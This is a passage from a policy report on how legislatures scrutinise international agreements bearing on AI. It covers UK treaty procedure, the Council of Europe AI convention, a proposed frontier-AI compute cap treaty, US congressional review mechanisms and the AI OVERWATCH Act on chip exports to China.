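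Hansard records that Lord Callanan, speaking for the Conservatives in March 2026, accused the government of breaking a promise made in 1924. Arthur Ponsonby, a minister in the first Labour government, had told the Commons that the government would find time to discuss a treaty if the opposition or another party formally asked. Ministers repeated the assurance in 2010, when Parliament was considering the present act. Callanan twice asked whether the government still felt bound by it. Baroness Chapman, the Foreign Office minister, replied that she did not know why the debate on the Chagos treaty had not taken place.

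Governments sometimes extend the period to allow a debate, as Chapman noted ministers had done for a 100-year partnership treaty with Ukraine. But this check is not much use against a treaty that the government wants to protect, because it works only when the government agrees to it.

### The Lords committee's criticism and the government's reply

In September 2025 the House of Lords International Agreements Committee published *Treaty scrutiny in Westminster*, a report on the whole system. The committee called the 2010 procedure "a weak and insufficient mechanism for securing meaningful accountability".

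The committee's most practical complaint was that it had too little time. For free trade agreements, it receives the text after signature but before the 21-day period starts, which gives it three or four months. It doesn't get this extra time for other treaties. It had just over three weeks to report on the Chagos agreement, and Hannay said that it had recently sent the House a report on another treaty without taking any evidence.

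The committee wanted ministers to grant one extension whenever it made a reasoned request, unless they could explain why the delay was unworkable. It also wanted a central registry of significant non-binding instruments, with the texts sent to Parliament. It argued that, in the longer term, significant treaties should require Parliament's consent. Of these proposals, the registry matters most for AI, because a consent requirement for treaties would not apply to a memorandum.

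The government replied on 3 December 2025 in *Gov Response to IAC's Report on Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster* (2025), parts of which speakers quoted in the March debate. It held that the act strikes "a careful balance" and saw no strong case for fundamental reform. It promised to treat non-binding instruments like other significant policy commitments, which leaves ministers to decide which instruments are significant. The Conservative government before it had also resisted reform, judging by the title of the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Government rejects Committee's calls for increased parliamentary scrutiny of treaties*.

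Ministers did offer some practical help. Chapman said officials would give the committee a clearer list of forthcoming treaties and improve the explanatory documents. They would also encourage departments to share important texts soon after signature, unless policy considerations prevented it. These changes don't require legislation and should make the 21 days more useful.

Chapman argued more broadly that Britain is not unusual, because its Parliament has as long to examine a treaty as Canada's and longer than Australia's or New Zealand's. Goldsmith replies that most countries require their legislature's approval for at least some treaties, including countries where, as in Britain, a treaty does not automatically become domestic law. Both claims can be true, because Chapman was comparing how long legislatures have to examine a treaty and Goldsmith was comparing whether they can refuse it.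 For a contested AI treaty, the power to refuse seems more important.

Chapman was less convincing on non-binding instruments. She described them as uncontentious documents on subjects such as shared values, women's rights or saving the rainforest, and said that they do not make new policy. Fox had already given a counterexample, a non-binding deal with the US on medicines. According to Hestermeyer, its pricing clauses have a significant effect on Britain's public health sector. Chapman also gave a good argument for a registry by admitting that she did not know how many such instruments she had signed in almost two years as a Foreign Office minister, and warning that counting them across government might take too long.

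Lowe gave the best evidence for flexibility. He considered a non-binding deal with the US probably Britain's most important trade agreement of recent years, because it lets 100,000 British cars a year enter the US at a 10 percent tariff instead of a threatened 27.5 percent. A government facing that threat has good reason to sign quickly. But a registry would not have delayed the signing, since officials could enter the text afterwards. The need for flexibility is therefore a much stronger argument against a compulsory vote than against compulsory disclosure.

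### Memoranda with AI companies

The British government also signs memoranda with AI developers, including one with the Canadian company Cohere on "AI opportunities". *Topic taxonomy suggestions experiment*, a prototype for sorting documents on the government's website, lists the Cohere memorandum among the documents most similar to the technology deal with the US.

The American deal and the company memorandum have similar titles, but ministers could have turned only the American deal into a treaty and brought it under the 2010 act, because companies do not make treaties with states. Even a binding contract with an AI developer would fall outside the act, although it could be subject to other controls, such as public procurement rules.

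Computer Weekly's opinion article *Deconstructing the UK-US Tech Prosperity 'Deal'* argues that politicians like memoranda because they can make important-sounding announcements while avoiding procurement and delivery, and that companies like the association with government. These motives are hard to prove, but a memorandum does allow a minister to announce a partnership before anyone has settled what either side must deliver.

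Parliament can respond with written questions and committee hearings, where members can question the companies as well as ministers. But members need to know what to ask. AISI, for example, tests leading models before their release, and the foreign affairs minister Chris Elmore told the Commons in December 2026 that it has strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic (UK Parliament's *USA* (2026)). If AISI's access to models depends on goodwill, a company could restrict it without breaching any legal duty, and Parliament might not find out unless AISI or a minister said so.

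### The prime minister's four guardrails

On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for urgent international agreement on AI safety. He was speaking to the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the chairs of Commons select committees. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out his four "guardrails":

- People can make AI do what they want, tell when it is going wrong and step in.
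- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants the group's leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The leaders' summit is on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. AISI is due to publish proposed international standards before the preceding G20 meeting in Miami.

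Parliament's formal role would depend on what the leaders signed. G20 summits usually produce political declarations, which the 2010 act would not cover. Ministers could announce the compact in a statement, MPs could question them, and a committee could hold an inquiry, but the compact could begin without Parliament's agreement.

A treaty subject to ratification would have to go through the 21-day procedure. The Commons could delay it if MPs obtained a debate, but could not amend it. Lord Lilley, a Conservative peer, argued in the March debate that scrutiny after negotiation comes too late, because Parliament can only accept or reject a finished text and would reject only a plainly harmful one. Parliament would be especially unlikely to reject a compact that Britain had itself proposed and hosted.

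Some binding arrangements can also fall outside the procedure. Hannay complained that the committee had no part in approving Britain's decision to join an interim system for settling World Trade Organization disputes, which obliges Britain to accept rulings. Chapman promised to consider how agreements among several countries are treated. Their treatment could matter if Britain joined an existing AI arrangement instead of ratifying a new treaty.

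Parliament would have more influence over domestic law. Ministers would probably need legislation to make developers report incidents or admit independent experts, and both Houses could amend the bill. A non-binding compact would also leave Parliament free to write different rules without putting Britain in breach of international law.

The best opportunity may come before the summit. Lilley wanted Parliament to debate the government's negotiating aims at the outset, and Goldsmith saw merit in the idea. For free trade agreements, ministers already give the committee their strategic approach, information about negotiating rounds and a look at the draft before ratification. Lord Stevenson, a Labour peer, proposed extending this practice to all treaties. Ministers could do the same for the Manchester Compact without changing the law, even if the compact never became a treaty. A select committee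 could also start taking evidence on AISI's proposed standards as soon as the institute published them, without waiting for ministers.

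## The Council of Europe's AI convention and national parliaments

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first binding treaty about AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened it for signature on 5 September 2024. The Council has 46 member states, including all 27 EU countries. The United States, Britain and the EU signed the convention on the first day. Unlike the memoranda on technology, it takes effect only after enough signatories ratify it, so legislatures can usually reject it before it binds their countries.

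The Council of Europe's AI convention (Council of Europe, 2024) is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it doesn't mention frontier models. Countries that join must manage the risks of AI systems, give people a way to contest decisions made with those systems, and consider whether to ban certain uses.

### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty register (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*) listed the EU and 20 states as signatories. Fifteen of those states belong to the Council of Europe. The other five are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Only the EU had ratified, and the convention was not in force.

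A treaty like this one goes through five steps:

1. **Negotiation.** Preparatory work began in 2019. The member states drafted the text with the EU, the United States and other non-members, and the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopted it on 17 May 2024.
2. **Signature.** A government signals support and its intention to consider joining.
3. **Domestic approval.** Each signatory follows its own rules, which often include a vote in parliament.
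4. **Ratification.** The government deposits its formal consent with the Council of Europe's Secretary General.
5. **Entry into force.** According to the final clauses of the Council of Europe text, this takes five ratifications, at least three of them from member states. The convention then starts on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so a fifth ratification on 15 January would bring it into force on 1 May.

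The EU's ratification counts towards the five that the convention needs to enter into force, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member. It also makes those three harder to get. The EU ministers' *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) says that only the EU has the power to join, so its 27 countries will not ratify separately. That leaves 19 Council of Europe members that could provide the three, and 15 of them have signed.

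The decision allows one exception. If the EU cannot get 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, which will oversee the convention, the European Commission should propose letting EU countries join as well. But the conference will settle its voting rules only after the convention takes effect, so this exception cannot help bring it into force.

### What a signature requires

Signing the convention commits a state to little beyond the usual duty not to defeat a treaty's object and purpose. A government would probably need to do something extreme to breach that duty, such as building an AI system to suppress votes. Signing doesn't require a state to pass a law, appoint an oversight body or report on its progress.

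Governments still get credit for signing. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports that the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law". He means that it has the form of a binding treaty but so far works mostly as a signal. The article adds that governments may be wary of the Conference of the Parties, which could gradually narrow their freedom to regulate while competitors stay outside the convention.

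Parliaments don't seem to be the main cause of the delay. Switzerland signed in March 2025, and its government planned to put a bill out for consultation by the end of 2026, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Regulation of AI*. The consultation is now scheduled for spring 2027, according to *Artificial intelligence* by OFCOM, the Swiss communications office. Swiss legislators will therefore probably not receive a bill until more than two years after signature. North Macedonia signed in May 2026, and its government said it would next analyse the convention and align national law with it, according to the news site Meta.mk. Britain had not ratified two years after signing, although its parliamentary procedure can finish in 21 sitting days.

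A country stays out of the convention unless it acts to join. This default protects parliaments from commitments they haven't approved, but it also lets a government take credit for signing without asking parliament for a vote.

### How the EU gave its approval

The EU's path is the only complete example so far.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 18 August 2022 | The European Commission asks for authority to negotiate |
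| 5 September 2024 | The EU signs |
| 3 June 2025 | The Commission proposes that the EU join |
| 29 July 2025 | EU ministers ask the European Parliament for consent |
| 27 January 2026 | Two parliamentary committees back consent by 77 votes to 19, with 8 abstentions |
| 11 March 2026 | The Parliament consents by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions |
| 21 April 2026 | EU ministers approve the convention |
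| 15 May 2026 | The EU ratifies |

Ratification came just over 20 months after signature. The Parliament had the request for about seven and a half of those months, and almost nine had passed before the Commission made its proposal, so skipping the vote would have removed only part of the delay.

The European Parliament could have stopped ratification by refusing consent, but it could not amend the convention. In its committees' report, *Recommendation on the draft Council decision* (2026), the two members who led the work noted that the convention does not explicitly require human oversight of AI systems, which they considered relevant to the risks of AI agents. They could not add this requirement, so they pointed to the one in the EU's AI Act and encouraged other signatories to adopt the same standard. The proposed resolution contained only the Parliament's consent and instructions to its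 president on whom to notify.

The European Parliament had more influence through the AI Act. It adopted the Act jointly with EU ministers in June 2024, before the EU signed the convention, and the EU will implement the convention mainly through the Act. EU legislators therefore voted on the main implementing law while they could still amend it, which avoids Lord Goldsmith's objection that such votes come too late.

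### What parliaments could no longer change

A December 2023 draft of the Council of Europe's AI convention still had alternative wordings in brackets. Governments settled the text, including two limits that are important for frontier AI, before any parliament considered ratifying it.

The first concerns private companies. Countries must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, Article 3 lets each country either apply the convention's main principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures". These measures must fit the convention's purpose, but governments have a lot of room to decide what they are. Most frontier developers are private companies, so this choice determines much of what the convention would require of them.

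The second is an exclusion for national security. Countries need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. National defence is outside the convention altogether. EU ministers have told the Commission not to discuss national security activities at the Conference of the Parties.

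The convention also mostly excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A developer's training runs could therefore fall outside it. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions for national security and most private-sector activity to make the convention less effective.

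Changing these limits later would be difficult, because an amendment takes effect only after every party accepts it. The convention expressly permits a parliament to pass stricter rules at home, but those rules would not bind other countries, and a developer might be able to move some of its work abroad.

### Reservations and declarations

Legislatures often use reservations to get some influence over a finished treaty. A reservation excludes or changes part of a treaty for the state that makes it. The AI convention allows only one reservation, which lets federal states limit their obligations where their constituent states or provinces hold the power to legislate. The central government remains bound, but it only has to inform those states or provinces of the relevant provisions and encourage them to act.

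A government can make this reservation only when it signs or ratifies, according to a note from the Council of Europe's treaty office for countries that join later (Council of Europe (2025)). No signatory had made a reservation by October 2026. If the US Senate took up the convention, it could ask for this reservation but could not exempt the United States from other articles. It could also attach conditions that apply at home, such as regular reports from the president.

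Declarations are more promising, because each country must declare, at signature or ratification, how it will cover private companies. According to Overheid.nl, Norway declared on the day it signed that it would apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies. The EU will apply those principles and obligations through the AI Act, while Ukraine chose other measures. A parliament elsewhere could refuse to approve ratification until its government promised a declaration like Norway's.

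However, a country may change its declaration at any time, and the convention doesn't require a parliamentary vote on the change. A legislature that cares about the choice should put it in a statute, so that ministers cannot reverse it just by notifying the Council of Europe.

### Could a treaty limiting frontier AI wait for ratification?

Some researchers have proposed treaties that would restrict frontier AI directly. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a cap on the computing power used to train a model. He assumes that the NATO countries and China would sign, and that some countries outside the agreement would keep a smaller capacity to build frontier AI.

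Such a treaty could follow the same five steps, but the delays would matter more. Finke takes American models to be about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and an approval process as slow as the EU's would last almost three times as long as that lead. Developers also release new models faster than that. OpenAI previewed o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, a week after the EU signed the convention. It released a successor, o3, in April 2025, before the Commission had proposed that the EU join.

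Broad principles on human rights can remain useful after a wait like this, but a numerical cap may not. Finke points out that better algorithms and training data would keep improving models even under a fixed cap. If negotiators set the cap at signature, developers might be able to build considerably more capable models under it by the time the treaty took effect. Companies would also have a reason to rush through large training runs before the cap began.

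The cap could apply provisionally from signature and lapse unless legislatures approve it within, say, six months. This would limit the rush and still give legislatures a real vote. But some companies would have to cancel training runs under a treaty that legislatures might never approve. Some countries would also need new legislation before they could restrict companies at all, so their parliaments would have to act early anyway.

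A treaty capping AI training would also need a different threshold for entry into force. Any five countries could bring the AI convention into force if at least three were Council of Europe members, but a training cap would achieve much less without the United States or China. Negotiators would probably require both to ratify. If the president submitted the treaty to the Senate, just over a third of the senators present could stop it from taking effect anywhere.

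### What an exit clause does to approval

A legislature that approves a treaty also approves its exit clause. These clauses vary widely and affect how long a commitment is likely to last.

| Agreement | Reason needed to leave | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention | None | Three to four months |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Extraordinary events | Three months |
| START, on US and Soviet nuclear arms | Extraordinary events that endanger supreme interests | Six months |
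| Paris Agreement on climate change | None, but only after three years in force | One year |
| Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 | None, after a minimum term of about 14 years | Two years |
| Finke's proposed AI treaty | Extraordinary events | Four months |

The AI convention is fairly easy to leave, even by Council of Europe standards. The EU took 20 months to ratify it and could leave in four months. By comparison, Russia gave notice on 30 October 2025 that it would leave the Council of Europe's convention on preventing torture, and had to wait until 1 November 2026 for the withdrawal to take effect, according to the Ukrainian outlet Novyny.LIVE.

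Finke chose four months by imagining that a country outside the treaty acquires enough chips to match the leading signatories. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so signatories could leave in time to stay ahead. This is sensible for a government worried about falling behind, but a legislature that votes for five years of restraint might secure only four months of it if the executive can withdraw alone.

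The requirement for extraordinary events may not prevent this, because the departing state is the first to judge whether they have occurred. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, citing American hostility, and many other parties still don't recognise the withdrawal. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. President George W. Bush argued that the treaty hindered defences against terrorists and rogue states. The Senate had approved it in 1972 but did not vote on leaving it.

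Removing the exit clause may not be an improvement. Finke argues that governments will want a way out because their view of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly, and that without one they may refuse to sign the treaty or may break it. Under the Vienna Convention, a state can generally leave a treaty that has no exit clause only if the other parties agree or the parties meant to allow withdrawal. Finke would omit the clause only if no country outside the treaty had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

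A legislature could keep the clause but require a vote before the executive uses it. Four months is enough time for a debate, and the law could allow a faster procedure in an emergency.

Finke's treaty would also leave its most important terms, the conditions for relaxing the cap, to be settled later. It would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose those conditions. If governments could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. Legislatures voting at the start would not know what level of safety would justify larger training runs, and governments could settle that question without them. Legislatures could limit their approval to the first five years and require a second vote once the conditions were in writing.

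## The Iran nuclear agreement, arms sales and AI chips: the power to disapprove

Congress sometimes uses a report-and-wait law to give itself a vote on deals that the president would otherwise make alone. The best-known example covered the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which could go ahead unless Congress passed a resolution of disapproval. Ten years later, members of Congress proposed a similar review for exports of advanced AI chips to China.

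### The Iran review

On 14 July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from economic sanctions. The Obama administration regarded the agreement as a political commitment without legal force, so Congress would ordinarily have had no vote.

Two months earlier, however, Congress had passed the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015, by 98 votes to 1 in the Senate and 400 to 25 in the House. The act covered any nuclear agreement with Iran "regardless of the form it takes", so the president could not escape review by choosing a non-binding text. It set out these steps:

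1. The president had five days to send Congress the agreement, its annexes and related materials, along with an assessment of whether the United States could verify Iran's compliance. Obama sent them on 19 July.
2. Congress then had 30 days to review the agreement, or 60 if it arrived between 10 July and 7 September, when members are often away. The review therefore ran until 17 September.
3. During the review, the president could not lift any sanctions that Congress had imposed by statute. If both houses passed a resolution of disapproval, this bar would last another 12 days while he considered it, and 10 more if he vetoed it.
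4. If the resolution became law, the president would lose the power to lift those sanctions under the deal. Otherwise he could go ahead.

The act left Obama free to conclude the agreement and held back only the main American concession. The other governments could plan for this. The UN Security Council endorsed the agreement on 20 July, which annoyed some members of Congress, but it did not take effect until October, after the review had ended.

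On 10 September the Senate voted 58–42 to end debate on a resolution of disapproval, two votes short of the 60 needed, so the resolution itself never came to a vote. Two more attempts that month also failed. On 11 September the House rejected a bill to approve the agreement by 269 votes to 162. That vote had no legal effect because the agreement did not need approval. The deal went ahead without Obama having to use his veto, although majorities in both houses had opposed it.

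House Republicans also argued that the review had never properly begun because Congress had not received two confidential arrangements between Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate. The administration said it did not have copies to send. The House voted 245–186 that Obama had not met the act's requirements, but the administration treated the review as finished on 17 September. The act did not say who should settle such a dispute. A similar law for AI agreements would probably lead to similar disputes over classified test results, so it should specify who decides whether a submission is complete.

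The act gave Congress no vote on leaving the deal. In October 2017 President Trump declined to make one of the regular certifications that the act required. This gave Congress 60 days to restore sanctions through a fast-track procedure, but Congress passed nothing. On 8 May 2018 Trump announced that the United States was withdrawing and would reimpose the sanctions.

The withdrawal fits Hathaway's argument that presidents find it easier to abandon agreements that Congress never approved. But Obama had little prospect of winning that approval, so the realistic alternative in 2015 was probably a different agreement or none at all.

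### The arithmetic of a veto

Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 of the 435 representatives and 67 of the 100 senators if everyone votes. A president can therefore save a deal with the support of either 146 representatives or 34 senators.

The table shows how much the rule matters, assuming every member votes, the president wants the deal, the vice president breaks Senate ties in its favour, and senators cannot prevent a vote by prolonging debate.

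| Rule | Votes that stop the deal | Votes that save it |
|---|---|---|
| Either house can cancel it (unconstitutional since 1983) | 218 representatives or 51 senators | 218 representatives and 50 senators |
| Both houses together can cancel it (unconstitutional since 1983) | 218 representatives and 51 senators | 218 representatives or 50 senators |
| Congress must pass a law to disapprove it | 290 representatives and 67 senators | 146 representatives or 34 senators |
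| Congress must pass a law to approve it | 218 representatives or 51 senators | 218 representatives and 50 senators |
| The Senate must consent to it as a treaty | 34 senators | 67 senators |

Under a disapproval law, 34 senators can save a deal by voting to uphold the president's veto, the same number that could defeat the deal if it were a treaty. When the rules allow a filibuster, as they did in the Iran case, 41 senators can also save the deal by blocking a vote on disapproval, which spares the president the embarrassment of a veto.

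Forty-two senators supported Obama on the Iran nuclear agreement, enough to block a final Senate vote on the resolution of disapproval. If the resolution had reached him and he had vetoed it, its 58 supporters in the Senate would have been nine votes short of the two-thirds needed to override the veto, and the 269 House members who voted against approving the agreement would have been 21 short.

If Congress had had to approve the agreement, Obama would have needed the votes of 56 more representatives and eight more senators. Some members might have voted differently if their votes had decided the outcome, and Obama might have bargained harder with Iran or with Congress. But the gap is so wide that the agreement would very likely have failed.

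Under an approval rule, congressional leaders can kill a deal by never scheduling a vote. Even a popular agreement could fail because the Senate was busy with other business. A law can prevent this by requiring a vote by a fixed date and limiting debate.

### Why the president can veto a disapproval

Before 1983, many laws let Congress cancel an executive decision without the president's agreement. The case that ended this practice involved Jagdish Chadha, a student who had stayed in the United States after his visa expired. An immigration judge suspended his deportation, but the House of Representatives used a power in immigration law to reverse that decision on its own.

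In *INS v. Chadha*, the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the House could not on its own overturn the executive branch's decision to suspend Chadha's deportation. The House had changed Chadha's legal rights, which the Court regarded as making law. The Constitution requires both houses to pass a bill and present it to the president, who can veto it. The Court soon applied the same reasoning to laws that let both houses act together without the president.

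After the decision, Congress could still require a report and a waiting period, and pass a law disapproving whatever it received. But that law now needed the signature of the president, who had usually taken the action Congress wanted to stop. In practice, Congress now needed a two-thirds vote to override a veto, when a majority had been enough before.

Justice Byron White warned in his dissent that the ruling would undo provisions in nearly 200 statutes. Congress had granted presidents broad powers on the understanding that it could cancel particular uses of them. The Court removed Congress's power to cancel but generally let presidents keep the powers they had been granted.

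Congress can recover most of what it lost by requiring approval instead. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, pointed out in a 1984 lecture that a law could make each use of a power depend on Congress passing a short bill to confirm it, under rules that guaranteed a prompt vote. Both houses and the president would take part, as *Chadha* requires, but either house could still refuse by majority vote. In the table, this rule has the same vote totals as the old one-house veto.

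Congress has seldom chosen this option outside trade. It is more work, since members must vote even on decisions that nobody opposes. Members may also prefer a rule that lets them criticise a deal without being responsible for it, and the votes on Iran let many of them do that.

### Arms sales

Arms exports have the longest record of this kind of review. Since the 1970s the executive has had to notify Congress of large proposed sales and then wait, usually 30 days, or 15 for sales to NATO members and a few other close allies. The president can skip the wait by declaring an emergency. Congress has never blocked a sale by passing a resolution of disapproval.

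Before *Chadha*, the two houses of Congress could together block an arms sale without the president's agreement. In 1981 President Reagan wanted to sell radar surveillance aircraft to Saudi Arabia. The House voted 301–111 against the sale, but the Senate sided with Reagan 52–48 after he gave senators written assurances about how the Saudis would use the aircraft.

After *Chadha*, Congress rewrote the law so that a resolution of disapproval had to go to the president, who could veto it. The first major test came in 1986, when Reagan proposed selling missiles to Saudi Arabia. Congress voted against the sale by 73–22 in the Senate and 356–62 in the House, which would have blocked it under the old rule, but Reagan vetoed the resolution. He also dropped the shoulder-fired Stinger missiles, the most controversial part of the package. The Senate then voted 66–34 to override the veto, one vote short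 of the two-thirds it needed.

In May 2019 the Trump administration declared an emergency and approved 22 arms transfers worth about $8 billion, mainly to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The Senate passed resolutions against all 22, and the House passed three of these in July. Trump vetoed the three, and the Senate failed to override him. Each override attempt received 45 or 46 votes, well short of the required two-thirds of senators voting.

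### Influence without a vote

Defenders of arms-sale review argue that this record of defeats leaves out most of what happens. The State Department usually sends a proposed sale to the leaders of both parties on the two foreign affairs committees before it formally notifies Congress. If any of these four members objects, officials customarily delay the formal notice while they try to address the objection. No statute requires this informal hold, so no court would enforce it.

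Holds have changed some important deals. Members of Congress delayed a sale of F-16 fighters to Turkey while Turkey was blocking Sweden from joining NATO. The Turkish parliament approved Sweden's membership on 23 January 2024, and the State Department formally notified Congress of the sale three days later. Turkey had other reasons to settle the dispute, but both governments had openly linked Sweden's membership to the aircraft.

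However, a hold lasts only as long as the executive respects it. Senator Robert Menendez had held up some of the weapons in the 2019 package for about a year before the emergency declaration overrode his objection. In February 2025 the State Department went ahead with a large sale of munitions to Israel over the objection of Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee.

The formal review still matters because it gives officials a reason to settle objections early. A public fight in the Senate is unpleasant even for a president who is sure to win it. But only four committee leaders have this kind of influence, and they bargain privately and need not explain themselves. A hold is also much more likely to win changes to a deal than to stop one the president badly wants.

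### The decision to sell H200 chips to China

Nvidia's H200 is a data-centre chip for training and running AI models, one generation behind the company's Blackwell chips. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell it to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The Commerce Department set conditions in January, including outside review of the chips and limits tied to sales to American customers. Trump also linked his approval to a 25 percent fee, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026).

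Congress did not vote on the decision, because it had already delegated export licensing to the Commerce Department. The public learned its scale only on 19 November 2026, when Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records showing that the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May. Tencent was to get 150,000 of them and Alibaba 75,000. The Pentagon now classes both as Chinese military companies.

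By May the two chipmakers had not delivered any of these orders, and Nvidia later said it had stopped sending H200s to China. Congress therefore still had time to cancel the licences before most of the chips left. If the buyers had taken delivery in the spring, it would have been too late, because a law cannot bring back chips already running in a Chinese data centre.

### A review modelled on arms sales

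On 18 December 2025, as the administration was preparing to approve such exports, Mast had introduced a bill that would let Congress review them. The bill covered the chips that matter most for AI data centres, starting at about the level of Nvidia's H20, which is weaker than the H200, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backed the bill, said it would use the same oversight process that Congress has used for arms sales since 1976.

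Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), an exporter would need an individual licence to send covered chips to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. At least 30 days before approving one, the Commerce Department would have to send two congressional committees the application, including the number of chips, the final user and all the conditions. Officials would also have to certify that:

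- enforceable safeguards would keep the buyer from supporting another country's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber operations;
- the sale would not reduce the supply of chips to Americans;
- the sale would not erode the US lead over the buyer's country in total computing power.

They would have to supply the analysis behind each certification. If the Director of National Intelligence disagreed with the department about the effect on American leadership in AI, Congress could also receive the Director's assessment.

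Congress could stop the licence by enacting a joint resolution within the 30 days. In the Senate, the resolution would follow the arms-sale procedure, which limits debate, so 51 votes would be enough to pass it. But in the House, it would get priority only after a committee had reported it, so a committee majority could block it by not reporting it.

The deadline was a bigger problem. A resolution is enacted only when the president signs it or Congress overrides his veto, and the Constitution gives him ten days, excluding Sundays, to decide. He could use 11 or 12 of the 30 days, leaving about 18 for both houses to pass the resolution and then vote again to override him. The Iran act had allowed up to 22 extra days for these last steps. In 2019, when no such deadline applied, Congress took almost eight weeks from the emergency declaration to the final House votes on arms sales.

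Members would also have to oppose each licence separately. The Commerce Department had approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy H200 chips or assemble servers with them, according to a *New York Times* investigation that Lau and colleagues cite. Blocking all of them could have required a resolution for each company and, quite possibly, a veto fight over each one.

Some of the president's supporters thought the bill gave Congress too much power. The activist Laura Loomer, quoted by Newsmax, warned that it would give Congress a veto and that a Democratic House could then "greenlight" sales to China. Neither objection fits the bill's text, because a resolution could only prohibit an export and the president could veto it.

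Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate in the November 2026 midterm elections. If Trump vetoed a resolution against a chip licence in 2027, overriding him would require the votes of every Democrat, 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. If licences instead required congressional approval, Democrats could refuse one in either house without any Republican votes.

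The bill's reporting rules might have had more effect than the vote it would have given Congress. Officials would have had to name a buyer such as Tencent or Alibaba, certify that the company would not help China's military, and show their reasoning to a committee whose chairman opposed the sales. Some officials might have refused to sign or asked for stricter conditions. Congress would also have learned the number of chips before the department approved a sale, in time to object.

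The bill would also have terminated every existing licence for covered chips to these countries and barred new ones until two weeks after the administration sent Congress a national security strategy on chip exports. Neither measure depended on winning a later vote. Since the administration could end the ban on new licences by submitting the strategy, the ban was closer to a forced pause than to a lasting restriction.

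### How the bill became a ban

The House Foreign Affairs Committee backed the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026 (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). That is far more than two-thirds, but members were voting for a procedure, and some of the same Republicans might hesitate to block a particular sale that their own president had approved.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, introduced a different version on 30 April. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) kept the certifications and the 30-day wait, but its section on congressional review dropped the resolution to block a licence. Congress could still pass an ordinary law against a sale, but without the guaranteed fast procedure. The bill also copied the Iran review by doubling the wait to 60 days for anything submitted between 10 July and 7 September.

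The Senate bill replaced the vote with a flat ban on the most capable chips. Its main threshold was a score of 21,000 on a Commerce Department measure of processing performance. The H200 scores about 15,800, so it could still have received a licence, but Blackwell chips could not. The ban also covered weaker chips that companies first marketed after 1 January 2026, which would have prevented Nvidia from designing a new chip to fit just under the threshold.

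In late June, Mast tried to combine the two approaches in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). His amendment included the ban and restored the resolution of disapproval. But it left out the fast procedure, so Senate leaders could have let the 30 days pass without a vote. It also limited a resolution to mentioning the type and number of chips and who would use them, presumably to keep other commercial details confidential.

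By then the sponsors wanted to attach the measure to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The House approved its defence bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, MeriTalk reported. That bill had no comparable chip provisions, Kasanmascheff notes. The Senate's negotiators were more receptive. They put the measure in a package of amendments and cut the ban from two years to 18 months, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks.

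Banks presented this version as support for the president. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) describes it as writing Trump's own restrictions into law. The key provisions it lists include certification to Congress but no vote to block a licence. Dropping the vote probably made the measure easier for Republicans to support, since they could restrict China without appearing to take a power from Trump.

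In early December 2026 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to include the measure in the final defence bill, the last approval it needed from congressional leaders. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the measure would bar Blackwell-class chips from China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad. Lau and colleagues had described the ban in an updated draft as permanent. Negotiators had not yet released the final text, so it was unclear whether it still included any vote on individual licences.

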